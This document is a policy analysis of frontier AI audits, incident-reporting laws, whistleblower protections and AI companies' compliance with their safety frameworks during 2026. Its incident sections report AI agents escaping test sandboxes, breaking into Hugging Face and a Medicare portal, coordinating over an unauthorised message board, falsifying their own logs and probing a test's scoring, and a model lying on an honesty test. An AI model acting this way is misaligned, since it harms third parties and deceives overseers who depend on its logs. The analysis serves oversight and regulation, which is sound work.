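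Illinois and California both let the company pay its auditor, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. Illinois also bars the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent crude bribes, but the company still chooses its auditor, so it can replace a strict one with a more lenient one the following year.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should earn money from a wider range of clients and disclose the terms of their contracts. Diversifying will be hard for a specialist auditor because there are so few large developers. If all six companies that signed the Accord used the same auditor and paid it equally, losing one of them would cost it a sixth of that income. For AAL-3, the paper requires the money to come from someone other than the company. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering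 its law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, so that companies would no longer choose their auditors or control their payment.

The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. California's power to suspend verification organisations and remove auditors from its register is a start towards this kind of oversight. The overseer would also need to re-examine some audits without waiting for a complaint, because a company that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain.

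### There are too few qualified auditors

A good audit of a frontier developer needs people who understand machine learning, biosecurity, computer security and how companies make decisions. Very few organisations employ all of them. Illinois deals with this by accepting auditors who have experience hiring or contracting experts in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect a lead auditor to work with subcontractors.

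They also want an accreditation scheme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a customer could see that an auditor was qualified to examine security but not biological risks. But accreditation doesn't train auditors, so strict criteria will make the first list of accredited auditors very short. If the criteria are loose, the state will be vouching for auditors who may miss serious problems.

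The shortage may be manageable at first because few companies need an audit. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models had passed the 10^26 threshold by mid-2026, though analysts expected about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will come from the same developers, and Illinois requires one audit per large developer, not per model. Starting with a few demanding audits would be better than quickly creating a large industry and discovering that most of its reports are worthless.

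### Secrets may leak

Companies legitimately worry about showing outsiders their model weights, training methods or the weak points of their filters. Other industries have ways to handle such risks. When one company considers buying another, for example, a "clean team" can examine confidential records without passing them on to the people who set prices or plan products. An AI audit team could work on a monitored computer at the company's offices, with each member seeing only part of the evidence.

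Illinois lets companies impose several of these precautions, including limits on taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the building. Such limits protect the company but weaken the audit somewhat, because an auditor who can't keep a copy of the evidence will struggle to defend an unwelcome finding if the company disputes it a year later. They could also create a problem for the auditor in California, where a verification organisation may lose its status for failing to keep adequate records. To address this, the company could store a sealed copy of the evidence that neither side could alter and that an overseer could open.

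Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that can watch the tests can prepare its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that keep the company from observing or influencing the auditor's work. The auditor can't be very sure of this if the company runs the entire environment.

### An audit against a weak policy

Even an excellent auditor can't make up for a lax framework. If a company has promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" before a release, and the minutes show that managers considered some, the auditor will report full compliance. Customers who see only that result may think an expert has declared the model safe. Much of the public similarly, and mistakenly, believes that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud.

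Auditors can partly make up for gaps in a company's safety policy by reporting them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policy, and to choose their own tests instead of accepting the company's. Using these outside standards helps most where a recognised good practice exists. No standards body has set a limit on how often a biological-weapons filter may fail, so auditors have no such limit to judge a company's filter against.

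An independent body could set a standard, as happens in accounting. Alternatively, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government license competing private regulators. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which these regulators would oversee. Private regulators could probably update their tests faster than a legislature. But if developers can choose their regulator, a regulator could win business by being lenient, so the government would need to check the regulators' results and withdraw licences.

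An earlier version of SB 813 was closer to that model. It would have let private organisations certify AI systems and might have given developers some protection from lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By January 2026, the bill instead proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The same analysis names Fathom as the bill's source, and a Fathom employee co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Legislators removed both the legal protection and the commission before the bill passed. Removing the protection was wise, because a developer could have used a lenient certificate as a defence in court. Without the commission, though, California has a plan for recognising auditors but no body to decide how much risk they should accept.

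## How incidents and internal warnings reach governments

An annual audit may not reveal until January that a safeguard failed the previous March. Governments therefore also need companies to report incidents to officials within days. These reports are the main evidence that a safeguard failed in use, since tests before release can only estimate how often failures will happen.

A company can report only the failures it notices. A lack of reports may mean that companies are careful or that their monitors are switched off. Employees sometimes know which is true, so some laws that require incident reports also protect staff who warn the authorities.

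### What companies must report, and how quickly

SB 53, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *critical safety incident* as any of four events:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
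4. a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four-part definition. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

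The difference is clearest when someone steals a frontier model's weights. If nobody was hurt, none of the three state laws would require a report under the first part of the definition, but a company that follows the EU Code would have to report the theft within five days.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four critical safety incidents | The same four | The same four | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
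| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
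| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No | No, the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply |

The Code gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm.

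California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". Suppose an engineer notices strange network traffic on 1 March, and the company confirms on 20 March that one of its models caused a critical safety incident. The company could argue that its 15 days to report began on 20 March. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) makes that argument harder, because its 72-hour reporting period begins as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same test. But neither state's rules take effect until 2027, so of the three, only California's were in force in the summer of 2026.

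An incident report to California can be very short, with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. Companies following the EU Code also report the chain of events, the root cause, what they have done in response and any related near misses they have found. Officials could learn much more about which safeguard failed from an EU report, though the company might need weeks to identify it.

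Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal described on the California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company whose systems an AI agent has attacked could use it. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, it will be difficult to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose model was involved. New York's first yearly report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. In all three states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to report them.

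### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The main dates, from OpenAI's technical report and the San Francisco news site Mission Local, are:

- May: OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents.
- June to July: agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet without permission.
- 11 to 13 July: agents attacked Hugging Face.
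- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. It made its role public later that month.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of an outside investigation.

The victim announced the attack four days before the developer recognised the agents as its own, so a reporting system that relied only on developers would have started late.

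METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local describes the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the test's answers, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how its scoring system worked.

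OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the investigators also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did in those 18 days, but they are much less useful for deciding when OpenAI should have known, and a reporting deadline depends on that date.

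Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed its three test incidents on 30 July, and Reuters reported a fourth in September. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a breakout at about the same time as Anthropic's first disclosure. Reuters also linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

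### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The reason is clear for three of the four parts of the definition.

The first part requires death or bodily injury from interference with a model's weights, and the third requires death or bodily injury from loss of control. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt. The second part requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised, meaning that a single incident caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The known harm to Hugging Face was far smaller.

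The fourth part is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury or financial loss. An agent that falsifies its own logs deceives its developer and makes the developer's monitoring less reliable. Mission Local says that SB 53 covers incidents "outside of an evaluation", but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, so the exception arguably doesn't cover an agent that hid its activity from the company.

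The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could argue that agents trying to understand a test's scoring don't show a greater danger of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. However, hundreds of agents cooperated to break into an outside company while some concealed what they were doing, and the same behaviour directed at a hospital network or a bank could be disastrous. The law doesn't specify how large the increase must be or what to compare it with.

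Snow's conclusion was defensible, but the statute didn't require it. He also spoke 16 days before METR published its account of the falsified logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The attack didn't meet California's definition, so the state's rule wouldn't have required a report however short its deadline. If the attack had qualified, and if OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July and the EU Code's five-day rule by 25 July, differences that would have mattered in an emergency.

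At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. An office that receives no reports can't easily tell whether a company has had no reportable incidents or has failed to report them.

### The Medicare files and Australia's response

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later.

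SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped. Opening the files caused no known injury and no loss near $1 billion, so only the fourth part of the definition could apply, and only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the required way. OpenAI would then have reported the incident to California, which may pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government. The law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office may send reports more widely, to "other governmental entities". None of the three state laws requires the developer to notify the victim, though other laws on data breaches might.

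The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On 10 November, it released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The review recommended that the government:

- consider a mandatory, time-limited system for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents;
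- explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
- consider changing the criminal law for cases of serious misconduct.

The government accepted the recommendations and said that it had begun work on them. On the same day, it announced plans for a law that would apply to every frontier AI company wishing to operate in Australia. These companies would have to:

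- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The first two duties apply before an incident, when OpenAI could have prevented the Medicare breach. They also apply during development, so Australia might avoid the EU's dispute over whether its law covers a model in testing.

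However, the announcement included no draft law, and the government has not yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". If Australia copied the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53, its regulator might never hear about another breach like this one. The review's emphasis on misaligned behaviour suggests that the government wants a broader definition.

### How much companies should have to report

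On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's defences and expose its private information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law.

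The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would probably fit OpenAI's description, and its use of "could" might also cover a failed attack. But the description requires a threat to confidential information as well as to security controls, so it might leave out an agent that takes over a public website without reading anything private. It also leaves out a model that deceives its own developer and never reaches anyone else's computer.

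Another gap in OpenAI's request is that a duty to monitor a model for serious incidents doesn't by itself require the company to tell the state when it finds one. To cover incidents during training, legislators would need to change which events count under SB 53's reporting rule, which already applies to unreleased models.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier, vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have uncovered weaknesses beforehand. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim and had an interest in defending his original bill. But he is right that SB 53's trigger is too narrow, because agents broke out of several companies' tests in 2026 without meeting it.

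A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when a monitor stops an agent that is trying to leave its sandbox. Near misses happen more often than disasters and can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone. If three companies reported that their agents had tried to escape in the same way, a regulator could warn other companies.

But too many reports could hide the important ones. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tests a day, and in one of every 1,000 the agent tries to reach a forbidden website and fails. If each attempt required its own report, this company alone would send officials 100 reports a day. Staff would soon skim them, and the company's engineers would be filling out forms when they could be working on the sandbox. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers list how to sort incident information among California's most important early choices.

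Legislators could avoid most of this problem by treating successful break-ins and blocked attempts differently. A developer would report promptly whenever its model got into an outsider's system without permission, whatever the damage. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face, Medicare, German website and Anthropic test incidents, producing fewer than a dozen reports in total. For blocked attempts, the developer could send totals and a few serious examples with the summaries of internal risk that large companies already send to California every three months. The law should probably also require a prompt report when a model deceives the developer's monitors, because the deception casts doubt on those totals.

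Companies may still hesitate to report something that a prosecutor could use against them. The Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence therefore recommended wider "limited use protections" in a letter to the prime minister on 12 October. If a company volunteered information about unauthorised activity, these protections would restrict how regulators could use it in enforcement action against that company. The rapid review also called for exploring such protections, but Piper Alderman noted that the government's announcement of the six duties didn't mention them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but doesn't stop the Attorney General from using them in court.

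Similarly, American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. This gives them a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed, and other crews can learn from those reports.

The same approach would suit AI near misses well, but it would be more dangerous for serious breaches, because a company could report an incident mainly to protect itself from a lawsuit. To prevent this, the protection should apply only to companies that report promptly, and regulators should remain free to use logs and testimony they obtain in other ways. For example, if OpenAI could have waited until 10 September to notify Australia and still received full protection, the rule would have done little to speed up the warning.

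### Which employees can warn the authorities

SB 53's strongest whistleblower protections apply to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the team that monitors agents would probably qualify, but an engineer in another department who saw falsified logs might not. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

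A covered employee can disclose information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own incident reports.

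The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what employees can safely disclose. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. The executives were permitted recipients if the employees were covered by the law and the executives had authority over them. To be protected, the employees would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the poor monitoring created a danger of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, or that it violated the law. Reasonable cause to believe the law was violated would be easier to show if OpenAI had promised the missing monitoring in its legal framework. When a framework is vague, employees have less they can safely report and auditors have less to check.

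The company can't use a contract to stop qualifying employees from making a protected disclosure, and it must tell them about their rights. An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

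Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the disclosures and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. If a similar warning reached this channel today, directors should hear about it within three months. That is better than an unanswered email, but too slow for a model due for release in two weeks.

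Employees who aren't covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections can still report violations of the act under California's general whistleblower law. That law may help them less when a practice is dangerous but legal.

Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee but adds its emergency agency to the list of recipients, so an employee can go directly to an office that receives incident reports. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's other laws.

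People who work for or with a model provider can contact the EU's AI Office through an encrypted tool that the European Commission opened in November 2025. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, even when answering follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco probably couldn't use the directive against an American employer, so their main protection is anonymity, which may not be enough if only a few people at the company had seen the evidence.

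## Where companies have kept to their published policies and where they have not

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have compared AI companies' conduct with their safety promises. They work mostly from what the companies publish, so they can miss promises kept or broken in private.

### Two scorecards

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies scored 53% on average, from 13%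 for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a zero doesn't prove that it broke the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. This limitation matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 companies scored zero, because some of them may have strong defences that they sensibly don't describe. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits its other results, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators.

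High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made neither passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions contradicted it. For example, Meta earned a point for its child-protection partnerships, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

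The study is best read as a baseline for what companies disclosed before SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. It predates every model in the cases below. The White House had no system for checking the commitments, and the researchers suggest that companies report on their progress six months after making any.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers more than promises. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades.

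| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. It organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and a company's response to that statement is one of the 37 indicators. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy. The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't check how much any one of them affected the result. OpenAI,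 Anthropic and Google also had the three highest scores in the White House study, which makes the top of the ranking more believable. However, companies score higher in both for publishing a lot.

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. But neither scorecard can establish whether a company followed a particular rule when it released a particular model. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, has made four accusations specific enough to examine.

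### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets several requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale inside the company, one requirement is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment."

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. The company had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to support a formal report on its safeguards for internal use. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53.

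OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and its internal experts agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

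The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column on possible harms, not the one that lists the required safeguards. The harms column warns that a model with both abilities could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors, so OpenAI can argue that the safeguards are meant for this combination. But a separate table on long-range autonomy already provides for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any domain. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little.

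The critics' reading is the more natural one, but the ambiguity was already there in April 2025, when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said only that the rule "probably" applied to High cyber models. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The evidence it did have was mixed. The system card mentions signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of work, but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as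 it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied the safeguards.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem in the system card, where its critics could find it. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release, which SB 53 would have allowed. Nolan reported that California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no authority has publicly decided who was right.

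The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had reportedly worked on their own for days, which made it hard for OpenAI to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

Several experts went further and argued that the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI didn't directly say whether the models were Critical, but it promised a technical report. Johnston thought a plain reading would put them at that level, but he conceded that the definition is open to dispute because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones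 used in the attack may not have qualified. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently hadn't given the Hugging Face models that rating.

### Google and the Deep Think update

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted by Gallagher. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

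The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document similar to a system card. The Midas Project concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model since the update, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

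That conclusion is plausible, but the accuser inferred it from the timing. The two test scores don't prove it either, because a mode that uses more computing time on each problem can score much higher with the same underlying model. The fairest comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think.

Google's first answer was weak even if it was accurate, because the quoted rule depends on how much performance improves, whether or not the underlying model is new. A rise in score from 31% to 85% looks like a material increase unless the earlier Deep Think was already close to 85%. Google's second answer was better, because if the additional tests were thorough and came before the launch, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the update and only failed to show the results. An auditor could check this from the dates of the tests and the version of the model Google tested.

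### xAI and its limit on lying

xAI had a much more precise rule. Under its August 2025 framework, it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, Gallagher writes. MASK is a test of honesty. It measures how often a model contradicts its own answers to neutral questions when a prompt puts it under pressure to lie.

One week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because the agent takes actions. For example, a chatbot that lies about a historical date does little damage, but a coding agent might falsely claim to have tested a hospital's software.

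xAI's argument would have been stronger if the framework had exempted coding models beforehand. A company may reasonably decide that a general honesty test suits some products badly, but it should then name another test that the product must pass. By Gallagher's account, xAI simply treated the rule as irrelevant to a model that failed it by almost 22 percentage points.

The next score to attract attention was Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she places it just under the limit, so it only makes sense as a rate of lying. The model may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed this test. A score one point below the limit isn't enough to tell which. The limit was also lenient, since a model could lie in almost half of the test cases and still pass.

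Outsiders could easily spot this departure because xAI had published a numerical threshold. If xAI had promised only "appropriate honesty", no one could have shown that releasing the same model broke a rule. The Future of Life Institute found a wider problem, which is that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to deploy a model.

### Anthropic and its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. This didn't breach its policy, because the company had always been free to revise the document. The dispute is over whether it should have kept the commitment, and how far its other commitments can now be trusted.

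Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has argued for the change by pointing to competition. If four companies are about equally close to a dangerous capability and the most careful one stops for a year, another will probably reach it anyway, and the careful company will have less money and influence to press for better safeguards.

The argument is strongest when rivals are close and the pause is long. It is weaker for short pauses, as OpenAI interrupted some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and still released its most capable model at the start of September. The argument also doesn't cover damage from a company's own tests. If Anthropic stops testing agents that might break into other organisations, it prevents those break-ins whatever its competitors do.

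Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the old policy, argued that it pressured staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's later conduct offers some support for this. In November 2026, the company stated that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. By then, such an admission no longer triggered a general duty to pause. But Anthropic made the statement in a securities filing, so its duty not to mislead investors may explain the admission better than the new policy does.

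Anthropic could also have reduced this pressure without dropping the pledge by letting an outside body decide whether a model had reached a threshold. METR has shown that an outsider with enough access can disagree with the company on this kind of question. But an outside decision would not reduce what the company would lose by pausing, so it addresses Karnofsky's concern better than Kaplan's.

The main objection is that outsiders needed the pledge most when it would be expensive to keep. A promise to pause is easy to keep while no pause is likely. Gallagher recounts that in July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who fund training would not accept lower returns. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the same month that it reported growing difficulty ruling out that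 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI research threshold. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid a pause, but outsiders have no good way to rule this out.

A joint pause would avoid the competitive problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having that option, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms others can verify. The endorsement commits them to very little in practice, because nobody has defined what would start or end such a pause and no company has promised to go first.

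Even if Anthropic was right about competition, dropping the pledge may have made its other voluntary promises less reliable. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but Anthropic can weaken those commitments too. The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to restore the pledge, but a pledge it couldn't withdraw just when it needed to pause would be more useful. That would probably require a contract or a law.

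### When companies did stop

Companies have also stopped work or limited products at some cost to themselves. The main cases from 2026 are:

| When | What the company did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long tasks | Failures that employees saw in use |
| August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Signs that Astra might be Critical, and the Hugging Face break-in |
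| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | The same |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| September | OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Astra's Critical rating |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent that got around internet restrictions |
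| September | OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

The limits OpenAI placed on Astra are the best evidence that a written policy can affect a major release, because they followed from the model's Critical rating under the company's framework. OpenAI might have imposed some limits without the framework.

Published policies seem to have mattered less in the other cases. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for the dishonesty and disregard for permission that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's staff and managers probably relied on their own judgement in that decision. No capability threshold appears to have required Anthropic to stop its evaluations.

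Incidents also changed the policies. In July, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use, and by November the company required such a review. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed that same month, probably influenced the change more than the recommendation did.

The effect of the law is harder to see. None of the companies said that a statute had forced it to stop. But Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI made its September decisions during that investigation, so its lawyers had good reason to favour caution.

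According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards, widened its review of its models' actions and notified affected organisations. The review had already found that agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

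These pauses are evidence in the companies' favour, because delays are expensive, but they don't show that the companies fixed the underlying problems. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. A stricter arrangement would require someone outside the team to confirm that the new controls worked before training resumed.

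### Which failures an audit or a law would catch

The four accusations differ a lot in strength. xAI appears to have broken a clear rule, and OpenAI probably broke a badly written one. Nobody has established whether Google broke its rule, and Anthropic changed its policy openly. These four cases can't show how often companies break their policies, because watchdogs look for failures and few people report that a company ran a test on time.

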